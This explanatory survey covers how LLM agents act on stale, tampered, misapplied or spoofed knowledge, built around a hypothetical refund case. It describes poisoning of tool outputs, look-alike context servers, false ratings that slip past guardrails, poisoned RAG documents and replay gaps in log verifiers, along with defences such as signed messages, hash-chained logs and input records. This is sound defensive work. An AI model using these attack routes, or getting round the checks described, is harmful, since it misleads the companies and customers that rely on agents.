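# How LLM agents act correctly on stale, tampered or spoofed knowledge

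## How an agent can act correctly and still be wrong

An LLM agent is a language model that carries out a task in steps, reading information and calling tools. It may answer a customer, change a program, order supplies or book a flight. Much of the information it needs, such as today's price, a company's rules or the state of somebody's account, isn't in the model, so the agent has to read it while working. *Knowledge* here means whatever the agent reads while working and treats as fact.

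An agent can reason correctly and still act wrongly if its knowledge is out of date, has been altered, belongs to another setting, or comes from an impostor. When an agent acts on wrong knowledge because it had no way to check for these problems, the result is a *provenance failure*. During such a failure, the model can follow its instructions, the tools can run without error, and the action can make sense to anyone who sees only what the agent saw.

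### Reading and acting

Siu, He and colleagues (2026), in *A Framework for Formalizing LLM Agent Security*, describe the agent's cycle with a cooking assistant. A user asks it for a healthy dinner recipe and an order for the ingredients. The agent searches a recipe database, asks the user to pick a dish, fetches the ingredient list, checks the pantry inventory and orders whatever is missing. Each action brings back an observation, and the agent chooses its next action in the light of all the observations so far. In symbols, the action at step *t* is

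*a*ₜ ~ *f*( · | *p*, *Tr*ₜ₋₁, *M*ₜ)

where *f* is the language model, *p* the user's request, *Tr* the sequence of earlier actions and observations, and *M* the memory that persists between sessions. The sign ~ means that the model draws the action from a probability distribution, so a second run may go differently.

Siu and colleagues represent the outside world as *E*, but the agent acts only on the observations that its tools return. If the pantry inventory still lists tofu that somebody ate yesterday, the agent leaves tofu off the order, and more careful reasoning won't correct the mistake.

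Knowledge reaches an agent by four routes. The most familiar is documents, such as web pages, files and policies that a search brings up. Another is the *context server*, a program that supplies an agent with data or tools, usually over the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard for connecting agents to outside sources. The MCP specification distinguishes "resources" (context and data) from "tools" (functions for the model to execute), though an agent can pick up facts from either. In July 2026 the maintainers of the Model Context Protocol (2026) counted close to half a billion downloads a month of its main software kits.

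*Agent memory* is information that an agent stores in one session and reads back in a later one. Agents also send each other messages, for example when one agent hands part of a job to another and gets a summary in return. The Agentic AI Foundation, an industry group, points out in *Your Agent's Memory Is a Software Supply Chain* that memory and messages can combine, as when one agent leaves a summary that omits an important constraint and whoever reads it later has no sign that the constraint existed.

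Agents often repeat wrong information that their tools return. In *Agents' Overreliance on Unreliable Tools*, Yang, Song and colleagues (2026) gave 14 models three tools and altered only the part of each tool's output that bore on the answer. In web search results, they replaced the correct value with a real one that was outdated or easily confused with it, such as the name of a former German chancellor. The altered value appeared in the agent's final answer in 68.0% of cases on average. The rate was 40.1% when a second language model's document summary contained one falsified headline claim, and 35.5% when a code executor returned wrong numbers.

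These rates don't prove a fault on their own, as Yang and colleagues acknowledge, because a search tool is meant to supply what the model doesn't know. So they also looked only at the questions that each model had answered correctly without a tool. On those questions, the models still followed the altered content 56.4% of the time for search, 26.8% for summaries and 33.5% for code. Some of these answers could be defended, since a search result should usually override an old memory of who holds an office. That reasoning doesn't apply to a fact that won't change, such as Laika being the first animal to orbit the Earth. All 14 models knew this without a tool, yet several answered "Albert II" after reading altered search results.

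### A refund of $350

In a hypothetical case, a company lets its support agent refund up to $200 without a person's approval. A customer with a valid complaint asks for $350 back. The agent looks up the refund policy, finds a limit of $500, and pays because $350 is below that limit. If it had read the correct policy, it would have passed the request to a person. Every step of the agent's reasoning was sound, but it paid $150 more than it was authorized to pay.

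Perhaps the limit really was $500 until March, when the company lowered it, and the search index still holds the old page next to the new one. This is a failure of *freshness*, which is whether knowledge is still current when the agent relies on it. *ContextNest* (Sulpovar, Konsynski and colleagues, 2026) opens with a similar invented story, in which a purchasing agent approves a vendor under a risk threshold that the organisation had already replaced. The search worked in the sense that the archived policy was relevant to the query.

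Alternatively, somebody with access to the page may have changed 200 to 500. In that case *integrity* has failed, because the knowledge no longer matches what its producer released.

A third possibility is that the page is the company's own, current and untouched, but sets the limit for customers in Australia, and the agent has applied it to a customer in Ohio. The agent has used the page outside its *intended serving context*, which is the agent, task, place and server for which the producer meant the knowledge. This context can be narrow. *Stored Is Not Supported* (2026), a paper on agents with lasting memory, gives the examples of a permission granted within a software project, which doesn't carry over to a financial audit, and consent to share something with one coworker, which doesn't extend to anyone else.

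The agent may also have connected to an outsider's server whose name closely resembles that of the company's policy server. This is a failure of *origin*, which is who produced the knowledge. Although the company did not produce the page, it may be fresh and intact, meaning unchanged since the outsider released it.

Only two of these four causes need an attacker. The other two, an index that keeps old pages and a search that ignores national borders, can occur without one. *StateWise* (Peng, Feng and colleagues, 2026) found signs that outdated facts do damage in real work even when nobody has planted anything. Peng and colleagues sampled 100 sessions in which people used coding agents, and had a model look for cases where an earlier fact guided a later action despite newer evidence that the fact no longer applied. The model proposed 60 cases, and 40 passed a check of the cited passages and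 their order in time. The consequences included failed tasks, corrections by the user and unsafe changes to code. Peng and colleagues call the 40 cases "candidates", which seems right because the order of events doesn't establish that the old fact caused the harm, and several cases may come from one session.

### What a hash or a signature can show

Two cryptographic tools help a reader check a file's integrity and origin. A *hash* is a short fingerprint that a program computes from a file, and changing even one character of the file changes the fingerprint. A reader who has the original hash from a reliable source can compute it again and compare. A hash doesn't show who made the file, because an impostor can also compute one for a fake page. To make a *digital signature*, which also shows origin, the producer hashes the file and signs the hash with a private key that nobody else holds.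 Anyone can then check the signature with the matching public key. According to *Digital Signatures*, a page from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a signature gives assurance that the claimed signatory signed the information and that nobody modified it afterwards. According to NIST's current standard, the recipient can also use the signature to demonstrate to a third party who signed.

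If the company signs its policies and the agent knows the company's public key, checking the signature would detect both the altered refund page and the look-alike server. The old policy and the Australian one would still pass, because the company signed them and no one has changed them since. To catch those, the signed text would have to include an expiry date or a region, and someone would have to compare it with the case at hand.

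*When AI Agents Commit* (He and Yu, 2026) describes a case where even a recent check isn't enough. An agent that places orders reads a vendor's certificate, and the issuer revokes it while the agent is still reasoning. The certificate's bytes haven't changed, so its hash still matches, but it no longer justifies the order. The agent's information has to be current when it acts, and a check at the time of reading can't guarantee that.

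### The failure stated formally

Kereopa-Yorke, Diaz and colleagues (2026), in *Oracle Poisoning*, give a compact definition, which they wrote for an experiment with false entries in a database that coding agents query. Let *G* be a store of knowledge, *T* the tool through which an agent reads it, and *A* the agent. The agent's conclusion is then *A*(*T*(*G*)). Someone changes the store from *G* to *G′*. The attack succeeds when

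*A*(*T*(*G′*)) ≠ *A*(*T*(*G*))

and the agent's reasoning over *G′* is internally consistent. Without the condition on consistency, the definition would also cover an agent that the change had merely confused. With it, the whole error sits in the difference between *G* and *G′*. In the refund case *T*(*G*) contains the figure $200 and the conclusion is "ask a person", while *T*(*G′*) contains $500 and the conclusion is "pay".

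As written, this defines an attack, so someone must have changed the store. An outdated policy fits the formula only if *G* stands for what the agent should have read and *G′* for what it did read. Peng and colleagues give a definition that needs no attacker. They treat a stored record as a labelled value with information about its time, scope, source and authority. They compare the record the agent retrieved with the currently valid authoritative record for the same fact and setting. A failure requires all three of these conditions: the retrieved record has the wrong value or doesn't apply to the task, the agent acts differently than it would have with the valid record, and the outcome misses the goal or breaks a safety rule.

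The second condition means that a wrong policy can go unnoticed. Suppose the wrong limit of $500 stays in place for a month when the true limit is $200. Under either limit, a customer who asks for $120 gets it, and one who asks for $600 is referred to a person. Only requests above $200 and up to $500 are handled differently. A company whose refunds are mostly $40 or $50 could have the wrong policy in its system for a long time with no visible effect until a larger request arrives.

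Even a careful agent cannot tell from its reads that something is wrong if those reads would look the same when nothing was wrong. Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *What LLM Agents See and What Users Say*, prove a version of this for two worlds in which the user gives the same instruction. If every read that the agent may make returns results with the same probabilities in both worlds, then any agent has the same probability of acting in both before it asks its first question. If the worlds look only nearly alike, the two probabilities of acting can differ by at most the total-variation distance between the transcripts, which is the largest gap between the probabilities that the two worlds give to any set of possible transcripts.

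In the refund example, the limit could be $500, or it could be $200 while everything the agent can check shows $500. The agent can't tell these cases apart, so if it pays the refund in the first case, it also pays in the second. It could avoid the error by asking a person every time, but then it would also ask whenever the page is right, and the company would gain little from having an agent.

Zhao and colleagues tested a situation close to this one. For example, a user asks an agent to cancel Sophia Silva's flight reservation, and there may be one or two reservations under that name. Across 36 agents and 16 tasks of this type, the agents acted in 80% of runs when one record matched. When two matched but the search returned only the first, with no sign of the second, they acted in 79%. When the search returned both, they acted in 20%. Three of the newest models, Claude Opus 5.5 and two GPT-6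 models, never acted when they saw both records, but acted in 93 to 100% of runs when the second was hidden. Better models respond better to a warning sign, but the search results have to contain one.

### Right by the inputs, right by the facts

An agent's answer can be supported by what its tool returned and still be incorrect according to the source data. Tao and Yin (2026), in *When Tools Silently Lie*, built a test that checks the two separately. In one task, an agent has to find the store with the highest revenue. The table lists $450,000 for Store B, but a program between the tool and the agent swaps the labels, so the agent receives that amount for Store A. The call succeeds without a warning, and the amount is plausible. An agent that answers "Store A" has read its input correctly but named the wrong store.

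With correct tool output, a GPT model running in three common agent frameworks solved 92 to 99% of 118 such tasks. In the altered condition, success fell by 26 to 39 percentage points. The drop was probably larger for agents that received altered output, because the averages include the 14 to 26% of runs in that condition that never did. The tables were small and synthetic, mostly a dozen rows or fewer, so the results show that the mechanism works but don't measure how often it occurs in an office. The agents could also have gone back to the source table, which Tao and Yin left unaltered, whereas the support agent in the refund case may have no second source.

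An action can pass both tests and still rest on a source the agent shouldn't trust. Suppose the look-alike server happens to show the correct limit of $200, and the agent refunds $150. The refund follows from the page and is what the company wanted. But the page came from an outsider who has no authority to set refund limits and could change the limit shown to $2,000 tomorrow.

*PIPES* (Kariyappa, Klingler and Suh, 2026) uses the term *provenance overreach* for content that goes beyond what its source has the authority to establish. In its example, a food-delivery listing contains descriptive tags written by the restaurant and a customer rating supplied by the platform. If the restaurant puts a rating into its tags, that is overreach, whether or not the rating is true. *The Crowd in the Machine* (2026), a study of that year's incidents with autonomous agents, draws on a related idea from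 philosophy, Alvin Goldman's 1967 causal account of knowledge. On that account, a belief is knowledge only if a causal chain connects it to the fact that makes it true. A belief held for another reason, like the impostor's lucky $200, isn't knowledge even when it is correct.

Whether this counts as a failure depends on what one is judging. By the definition in Peng and colleagues it isn't one, because the outcome was good, while Kariyappa and colleagues would flag it. The outcome is enough to judge the single refund, since the company has lost nothing. But even a run of good outcomes is poor evidence for the decision to leave the agent connected to that server, because an outsider still controls the next answer.

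### Hallucination and prompt injection

When an agent pays out under a limit that doesn't exist, the cause may be a provenance failure or a *hallucination*, where the model makes up a false statement. The two are easy to tell apart in principle, because the $500 figure appears in something the agent read only if the failure was one of provenance. *LLM agents security duality* (2026), a survey of agent security, also lists contaminated knowledge, outdated knowledge and hallucination as separate weaknesses. Training a model to stick closely to its sources is a sensible remedy for hallucination, but an agent that sticks closely to a wrong refund page will, if anything, pay the $350 more reliably.

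*Prompt injection* is closer to a provenance failure. Somebody hides instructions in material that the agent reads, and the agent obeys them. Siu and colleagues define the indirect form as a case where the agent follows instructions from an unauthorised source and the resulting action doesn't serve the user's task. A provenance failure requires neither condition. The refund page can simply state a limit without instructing anyone, and paying the refund is the task that the customer brought. Kereopa-Yorke and colleagues describe this as "false facts, not false instructions".

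A guardrail (a separate check on the agent's actions) can catch a planted instruction but miss false data. In an example from Kariyappa and colleagues, a user wants food from the highest-rated restaurant. One restaurant has a true rating of 4.5, and a dishonest competitor has 3.9. If the competitor puts an instruction to the agent in its tags, the guardrail detects this and blocks the purchase. If the competitor instead uses the tags to claim a rating of 4.9, the agent picks it as the apparent best, and the guardrail approves because the choice matches the user's request.

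There is also a middle case, in which a text contains neither an order nor a relevant falsehood and still sways the agent. Qu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Securing LLM Agents Need Intent-to-Execution Integrity*, keep this "judgment manipulation" apart from obedience to planted orders. Their example is a scientific paper that praises itself and thereby gets a better review from an agent. They require that an agent's decision stay the same under any added material that is irrelevant to the task:

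*J*(*q*, *d* ⊕ *δ*) = *J*(*q*, *d*)

Here *q* is the user's request, *d* the data that the agent must read, *δ* the irrelevant addition and *J* the decision. A support agent could fully satisfy this requirement and still pay the $350, because the refund limit is relevant to the task and an agent *should* decide differently when it changes.

The line between a false fact and a false instruction isn't always clear. A refund limit is a fact about the company's rules, but it also restricts what the agent may do. An agent could read the memory note "always use the production database", an example from the AAIF, as a description of past practice or as a command. A defence that looks only for commands will catch some false knowledge because it happens to be worded as an order, but miss the same content worded as a fact.

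## Why the action log does not show the error

A company that wants to know how a $350 refund came about will probably turn first to the agent's *action log*, which is the record of the tools the agent called, with what arguments and what result. A fairly complete log of the refund might look like this:

| Line | Tool | Arguments | Result | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | get_order | order 4471 | $350, arrived damaged | success |
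| 2 | search_policy | "refund limit" | "Up to $500 without approval" | success |
| 3 | issue_refund | order 4471, $350 | refund complete | success |
| 4 | send_message | customer, confirmation | sent | success |

If the limit really is $500, the agent did the right thing, and these four lines record it. Now suppose the limit is $200 and somebody has altered the page. The agent makes the same calls and gets the same results, so the four lines are identical. In both cases, the agent had permission to make every call, the arguments were well formed, every call succeeded, and the payment in line 3 was within the limit shown in line 2.

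The log holds only what the agent asked for and what came back, so anyone who reads only the log has no more evidence of an error than the agent had. An auditor who knows from elsewhere that the limit is $200 will see that line 2 contains the wrong figure, but still can't tell whether the page was old, altered, meant for Australia or served by an impostor. Each of these problems needs a different repair, such as rebuilding the company's search index or finding out who has been editing its policies.

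### What agents log by default

Many logs contain less than this one. OpenTelemetry is an open project whose formats many monitoring products share. Its *Semantic conventions for generative client AI spans* sets out what an entry should contain when software calls a language model, searches for documents or runs a tool. According to Smith (2026), in *Claude Platform Now Sends Agent Traces Straight to Your Observability Stack*, Anthropic began a public beta in October 2026 that lets developers export records of their Claude agents in this format.

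For each tool call, the conventions require recording the type of operation and, if the call failed, the type of error. They recommend also recording the tool's name, its description and an identifier for the call. The arguments and the result are "opt-in", so a developer has to switch them on. With the default settings, the company would see that its agent ran search_policy and issue_refund without an error, but it would not see the $500 or the $350.

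Recording retrieved documents is also opt-in. If a developer turns it on, the record should include at least an identifier and a relevance score for each document. For context servers, OpenTelemetry lists fields such as the method called, the address of the resource and the session ID.

OpenTelemetry gives good reasons for recording so little: the cost of storing large texts, regulation, and the need to give different people access to operational data and user data. A support agent, for example, reads names, addresses and complaints that the engineers who watch for slow responses don't need to see. For production systems, the conventions recommend storing the content separately and keeping only a reference to it in the log.

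Even a developer who switches everything on won't find standard fields for much of what the refund investigation needs:

| Missing information | What it could reveal about the refund page |
|---|---|
| Version | The company had replaced the page in March |
| Hash of the content | Somebody had changed 200 to 500 |
| Author | An outsider wrote the page |
| Time when the index last copied the page | The index was out of date |
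| Verified identity of the server | The agent had connected to a look-alike |

Some of these gaps are only partial. The log records the time of the search, but that time doesn't show how old the retrieved copy was. The conventions also recommend recording the server's address, but neither an address nor a tool's displayed name establishes who runs the server.

Developers can add their own fields, and the standard may still change. Wang (2026), in *OpenTelemetry GenAI Conventions*, reports that the project moved these conventions to a separate repository in June 2026, and that as of 21 August they were still marked as in development and had no official release.

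### Signed logs and receipts

Signing the log would reveal if someone later changed $350 to $150 in line 3. But in the refund case, nobody has altered the log, and it accurately records what the agent did. The false statement is on the policy page, so signing the log would only protect an accurate copy of that statement.

A signed log can also be inaccurate. Sokolov (2026), in *A Challenge-Nonce Freshness Gap in Project Veraison's TPM Reference Schemes*, works with an "Action Evidence Package", a signed record of what an agent did, who authorised it and what the outcome was. The software whose conduct is in question also writes this record. If somebody swaps the model for a cheaper one or disables a safety filter, the package remains "well-formed, correctly signed, and wrong". The signature shows which key signed the record, but not what state the machine was in.

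Sokolov's remedy is to tie the record to a security chip. The chip has a register that software can add to but can't overwrite. Each new measurement *m* changes the register's value by the rule

*PCR*ₙₑᵥ = *H*(*PCR*ₒₗ𝒹 ‖ *m*)

where *H* is a hash function, ‖ joins two pieces of data, and *m* is here the hash of the recorded outcome. The chip signs the register together with a random number that a separate verifier has just issued, and the verifier compares the register with the value it expects. Using an emulated chip and an open-source verifier called Veraison, Sokolov found that the verifier accepted a genuine package and rejected both a swapped outcome and a one-byte change.

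The verifier also accepted an old package when Sokolov resubmitted it, because it never compared the random number in the package with the one it had issued. Sokolov wrote a fix and reported the gap, and in July 2026 a maintainer approved a change that supplies part of that fix. Evidence about an agent can therefore go stale without failing its check, much as a policy page can. Even a perfect version of this scheme would not expose the bad refund, because it would prove only that an unmodified machine had accurately recorded a payment made under the wrong limit.

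A different weakness is that an operator can rewrite its own log after an incident. *Agent Flight Recorder* (Bindschaedler, Botha and Siebenbrunner, 2026) addresses this by storing in each entry a hash of the previous one, so a changed entry no longer matches the hash stored in the next. It also groups the entries into batches, computes one fingerprint for each batch, and publishes the fingerprints on a blockchain, where the operator can't replace them.

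To test this, they edited and deleted entries at ten positions in a log of 10,000 entries. The chain of hashes alone detected nine of the ten edits and nine of the ten deletions. It missed both changes to the last entry because there was no later entry to check it against. Adding the batch fingerprints caught all twenty changes. A second, forked version of the log was detected only when the fingerprints were public, because each version was internally consistent.

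Bindschaedler and colleagues acknowledge that once an attacker controls the machine, new entries may be false from the start, and the hashes will protect them as well as they protect true ones. They also acknowledge that the log may be incomplete, because an action that bypasses the recorder leaves no entry. The refund involved neither a compromised machine nor a missing entry.

Another approach is to have the service that receives an agent's call, rather than the agent's operator, create the record. In Figuera's *Notarized Agents* (2026), the service signs a receipt containing an identifier for the agent, the type of action, hashes of the input and output, the status and the time. The service encrypts the receipt so that only the agent's owner can read it, then publishes it in a public log. Even somebody who controls the agent and its operator can't forge a receipt without the service's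 key.

Figuera lists the scheme's gaps. An agent that calls no participating service leaves no receipts. A service can collude with the operator, and whoever runs the public log can hold back half the receipts while the other half pass every check. Services also have little reason to take part, and none did in 2026.

In the refund case, the payment service would sign a correct receipt for $350. Figuera describes these receipts as showing "what the world saw the agent do", rather than what the agent read or why it acted. A receipt from the policy server would be more useful. Figuera counts context servers among the services that can sign receipts, and the output hash in such a receipt would be a fingerprint of the page the server sent. The company could compare that hash with the hash of its current policy and see that they differ.

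### Recording what the agent read

That fingerprint is part of an *input record*, which shows what the agent read before it acted, including the version and source. One view is that companies should deal with provenance failures by keeping such a record, alongside the action log, for everything an agent reads.

Entries in Agent Flight Recorder have a "context provenance" field for this. It records the sources the agent retrieved (with a hash of each), the earlier tool results it used, and whether it was working in a test or live environment. In the refund example, line 2 of the log would identify the exact page the $500 came from.

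The hash can show that the page is false only when the company compares it with the hashes of the policies it has released. If it matches the policy from before March, the page was out of date. If it matches the Australian policy, the search returned the wrong policy. If it matches none of them, someone probably altered the page or an impostor supplied it, and the recorded source helps the company tell which.

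The comparison also shows whether the model was at fault. If the agent read "$200" and paid $350 anyway, it ignored a rule, and the company may want a better model or stricter instructions. Neither would help if the agent read "$500", because the payment was within the limit it read.

Input records are most useful when the company has to undo the effects of a false page. It could find the wrong refunds without them, by listing every payment above $200 that no person approved, but many decisions leave no such trace. Suppose the false page had instead shortened the deadline for complaints from 90 days to 30. The agent would have turned customers away, and each of these refusals would look like any other. If the company had input records, it could search them for the hash of the false page, find the customers whose cases relied on it, and remove every other copy that its agents still use. Otherwise,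 it would have to re-examine all its refusals.

Bindschaedler and colleagues tested how well their records support this kind of search. They planted a malicious document in a synthetic log and asked five questions, including which document was responsible and which calls followed. Searching the structured fields returned exactly the right entries for all five. A text search of an ordinary log couldn't reconstruct the chain of events, and for a question about safety checks it returned 79 entries, only one of which was right. They acknowledge that they wrote both the failures and the questions, and that they compared their system with plain logging rather than a mature audit product. The results are a good reason to store sources in separate fields, but they don't show how much time an investigator would save after a real incident.

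False knowledge can also spread beyond the first agent that reads it. The support agent might save "refund limit is $500" to its memory, and a week later another agent might act on that note without opening the page. Searching for the page's hash would then miss the second agent's refunds.

*From Agent Traces to Trust* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 71 works, describes a way to record an agent's run as a graph, which could let an investigator trace such a path. Some nodes are pieces of information, such as documents, memories, messages and tool results, while others are steps, such as a search or a payment. Labelled links show how the nodes relate, for instance that one text derives from another. The investigator could work back from the payment to the page, or forward from the page to the memory note and everything that resulted from it.

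Most of this is still a proposal. Wang and colleagues found no benchmark that tests the whole chain, and few systems that report any protection against tampering with their records. They may have missed some, because they built their collection by following citations from 15 starting works and didn't have a second person check their coding. Still, a company trying to trace a false policy through memory and several agents would be relying on methods that nobody has tested from end to end.

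### Reading and causing

If the search returned both the old policy and the new one, the input record would list both, and the agent's payment would suggest that it relied on the old one. But the agent might have misread the new page, or confused the limit with a figure from the customer's complaint. The record would show that the agent had the old page when it decided, but not that the page caused the decision.

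Wang and colleagues distinguish whether information *supports* a decision, meaning that it is a good reason for it, from whether it *influences* the decision. A false memory can cause an action without supporting it. When content may have flowed into a decision but no one has recorded whether it supported the decision, they draw only a "candidate" link, meaning that the content possibly contributed.

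To go further, an investigator would need to know what the agent would have done without the old page. Peng and colleagues include this comparison in their definition of failure. The comparison is hard to make afterward because a single rerun might differ by chance.

Bindschaedler and colleagues deliberately leave the model's written reasoning out of their records, even though it might seem to show what the action log omits. Its form varies between providers and versions, it raises privacy and intellectual property concerns, and a provider's contract may forbid logging it.

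How much this matters depends on what the company uses the record for. It may need to establish the cause of a loss to decide who should bear it. But if it only needs to find the customers it wronged, it can review every case in which the agent read the false page, although some of those reviews will find that the customer was not wronged.

A more serious objection is that the record is useful only after the harm is done. It doesn't stop the payment or raise an alarm, because nobody looks up the page's hash until someone suspects the page. That could take months, since most refunds come out the same under either limit. The company can absorb an extra $150 and write again to customers it wrongly refused. But if an agent deletes a database or sends confidential files to the wrong address, a precise record of what it had read may do little to repair the damage.

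The log itself requires fairly little time, storage or money. In tests by Bindschaedler and colleagues, the full system took about 48 millionths of a second and 512 bytes of storage per event, compared with 272 bytes for plain logging. They estimate that publishing the fingerprints for 100,000 events on an inexpensive blockchain would cost $2.30.

Keeping what the agent read is the larger burden. Nobody can recover a page from its hash, so if the policy page has since disappeared, the hash proves only that some page once existed. The company has to store old versions of its policies, which is easy. It also has to store the emails, account records and web pages that its agents consulted, which may contain a lot of personal information.

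Encryption only partly solves the privacy problem. Agent Flight Recorder encrypts each event under its own key, so a company can show an auditor three events out of a thousand without revealing the others. But each key is derived from a key for the whole batch, and anyone who obtains the batch key, for example by court order, can read every event in the batch. For the same reason, erasing one customer's data means destroying or replacing the batch key. Bindschaedler and colleagues leave open whether this would satisfy European data protection law.

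### Record-keeping law

Article 12 of the European Union's AI Act will require high-risk AI systems to record events automatically, though, as Bindschaedler and colleagues note, it doesn't prescribe cryptographic protection against tampering. The requirement was due to start on 2 August 2026, but an amending law known as the AI Omnibus has postponed it. Kennedys' *The 2025 European Commission EU digital omnibus package* lists record-keeping among the duties that the original proposal for that law would delay, and Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) gives the date in the final text as 2 December 2027 for systems that count as high-risk because of their use. For high-risk systems covered by Annex I, which deals with regulated products, the date is August 2028, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline*.

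As of December 2026, Article 12 doesn't yet bind anyone, and an agent that pays ordinary refunds may never fall under it. For agents that do, its effect will depend largely on which events regulators expect logs to record. The four-line refund log is an automatic record of events, but a company could keep thousands like it and still not be able to tell which policy its agent had read.

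## The case for knowledge that proves its source

An input record lets a company find out which page misled its agent, but only after the agent has paid the refund. Others think the agent should never have accepted the page. They want the agent, or software around it, to verify who issued a piece of knowledge before relying on it, and to check that nobody has altered it since, that it is still current, and that its producer meant it for this use.

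Advocates of signed knowledge don't expect a model to recognise a false page by reading it. A well-made false policy looks like a true one, and Patil (2026) argues in *RAGShield* that filters that judge the content of documents will have a harder time as attackers write more fluently. A signature is either valid or not, however fluent the text. Zhao and colleagues found that no agent can distinguish two situations if everything it can read is the same in both. Signatures offer a way around this result by giving the agent something that differs between the two. An outsider can copy the company's page exactly, but can't produce the company's signature for a version with $500 in it.

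Rajagopalan and Rao (2026), in *Protecting Context and Prompts*, add an argument based on "fail-stop" processors, a 1980s design that surrounds unreliable hardware with a checker that behaves predictably. They treat the language model as the unreliable part. The model may propose anything, but an ordinary program checks signatures and permissions before a tool runs.

### Signed instructions and context

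An agent usually breaks a task into smaller instructions, or prompts. A request to analyse quarterly sales might lead to a prompt to search a particular report for revenue. If somebody has tampered with that report, the agent may go on to write itself a prompt that the user would never have approved. In the design by Rajagopalan and Rao, each prompt is therefore a signed object:

*P* = (text, id, parent, policy, *σ*)

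Here *parent* identifies the prompt this one came from, *policy* lists what the agent may and may not touch, and *σ* is a signature over a hash of the other fields. Every prompt also includes the user's original request, so a checker can compare the latest step with it.

A new prompt receives a permission only if its parent, the tool and the organisation all grant it, and a prohibition by any of the three is enough to block access. For the allowed resources *A* and the denied resources *D*, the rules are

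*A*(child) = *A*(parent) ∩ *A*(tool) ∩ *A*(organisation)

*D*(child) = *D*(parent) ∪ *D*(tool) ∪ *D*(organisation)

An intersection is never larger than any of the sets that go into it, so permissions cannot grow from one step to the next. If the original request excludes password files, no later step can gain access to them, whatever justification the model generates.

The other half of the design protects the agent's "context", which here means its accumulated conversation, results and memory. Each context belongs to one *principal*, a named user or agent, and nobody else may write to it. It also has a sequence number that goes up with every tool call. If somebody copies an old signed request and sends it again, which is known as a *replay*, the number no longer matches and the checker refuses the request. To expose later changes to the history, the system extends a chain of hashes after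 each call, much as Agent Flight Recorder does:

*H*ₙ₊₁ = SHA256(*H*ₙ ‖ *σ* ‖ result)

where SHA256 is a standard hash function, *H*ₙ is the previous hash and *σ* is here the signature on the request. The context can also store proofs that earlier steps took place. An agent might then get to use customer data only if the context holds a proof that another step has made the data anonymous.

Rajagopalan and Rao report that the design detected every attack in six categories, with no false alarms and 1.8% overhead. They give one representative attack per category but don't say how many they ran, and they are withholding the full evaluation until the paper is accepted. Rajagopalan works for MACAW Security, whose platform the design extends. The result about shrinking permissions is more solid than the detection figure because it follows from how the sets combine, but it concerns what an agent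 may do, not whether its information is true.

In the refund case, the agent is allowed to search the policies. The search returns $500, and the chain of hashes, like a signed log, preserves that result faithfully. The $350 payment is also within the agent's permissions, and Rajagopalan and Rao acknowledge that they don't prevent misuse of legitimate permissions. If the company had written its $200 limit into the signed policy as a constraint, the checker would have refused the payment. The agent then wouldn't have needed the page for its limit, but somebody would still have to get the signed policy right, a dependence they describe as "garbage in, garbage out."

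### Signed messages from context servers

*MCPS* (Sharif, 2026) proposes signing the data exchanged between an agent and a context server. MCP itself has no signatures for messages or for tool definitions, the short texts that describe each tool to the model. Sharif also cites a scan of 518 servers in which 41% had no authentication.

Under MCPS, a server generates a private key and applies for a "passport", a signed file that links its public key to a web address. Passports are issued by a "Trust Authority", which any organisation may run. When an agent connects, its software checks that the address in the passport matches the address it has reached. An impostor therefore can't use a passport for its own address to pose as a server at another.

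The sender hashes a message and then signs the hash together with the passport's identifier, the time, and a *nonce*, a random number used only once. The recipient rejects the message if the signature fails, if the message is more than five minutes old (with a minute's allowance for inaccurate clocks), or if the nonce has been used before. Checking the nonce catches replays within the five minutes, and the time limit catches later ones, so the recipient can eventually delete old nonces.

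Authors can also sign their tool definitions. The signature covers the tool's description as well as its input format, because attackers mostly tamper with the description. The agent's software keeps a hash of each definition and checks the definition against it at the next connection. If the definition has changed, the software alerts the user by default, or refuses the tool at the stricter of the draft's five trust levels.

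MCPS has little formal standing. It is an Internet-Draft, a working document that individuals can submit to the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which publishes many of the internet's technical standards. Sharif, of the company CyberSecAI, submitted it on 14 March 2026 with an expiry date of 14 September. The IETF's page listed it as an individual submission with no responsible area director. The draft mentions 75 software tests for one implementation and 53 for another, but no trial against attacks.

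MCPS would reveal a change made to the refund page on its way from the server to the agent. It would miss a change in the server's own files, because the server signs whatever it sends. The message's timestamp doesn't help with an outdated policy either, because a server can sign a page from before March today.

Whether MCPS would expose the look-alike server depends on whom the company trusts. An outsider who owns a look-alike address can prove control of it and obtain a passport. If the company accepts passports only from its own authority, the agent's software will give the outsider's passport the lowest trust level and can refuse to connect. If the company also accepts an authority that issues passports to anyone with a web address, the outsider's passport is valid and the address matches, so MCPS would not expose the server.

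### Documents as a supply chain

Patil's RAGShield applies the same idea to stored documents. It is meant for *retrieval-augmented generation* (RAG), in which software searches a collection of documents and gives the best matches to a language model. Patil compares a false document in the collection to malicious code in a software update, as in the SolarWinds attack, where customers received the code from a supplier they trusted. Software makers can defend against such attacks by attaching a signed statement of where each build came from. Under RAGShield, government agencies would attach the same kind of statement to documents.

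Each document *d* arrives with an attestation:

*A*(*d*) = ⟨*h*, *s*, *τ*, *k*, *t*, *σ*⟩

The hash *h* covers the document after the system strips out hidden text, *s* is the source, *τ* is a trust score, *k* is the fingerprint of the signing key and *t* is the time. The signature *σ* covers *h*, *s* and *t*. The trust score is 1.0 for the Federal Register, 0.8 for agency publications, 0.3 for public comments and 0.1 for unsigned material. When the system searches, it multiplies each document's similarity to the question by *τ* raised to the power *α*. With *α* = 1, a public comment with a similarity of 0.9 scores 0.27 and ranks below an agency page with a similarity of 0.6, which scores 0.48.

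A further layer compares each new document with those already in the collection and flags it if it seems to contradict an authoritative one, lacks support from others, or lies far from the rest on its topic. Patil tested the layers with 500 Wikipedia passages, 63 false documents and 200 questions. The percentages show how often an attack succeeded:

| Attacker | No defence | Signatures only | Content checks only |
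|---|---|---|---|
| Outsider without a signature | 13.0% | 0% | 0% |
| Outsider with a forged signature | 8.0% | 0% | 0% |
| Insider with a valid key | 8.0% | 8.0% | 0% |
| Someone hiding text in a signed file | 8.5% | 0% | 0% |
| Insider who knows the defence | 11.0% | 11.0% | 0% |

Signatures stopped attacks by outsiders but made no difference against insiders. No attack in the table succeeded with all layers active, but none succeeded with the content checks alone either, so the test provides no evidence that signatures added protection beyond those checks. It also provides little evidence about real signatures, because the prototype simulated them with a simpler method in which signer and checker share one secret key.

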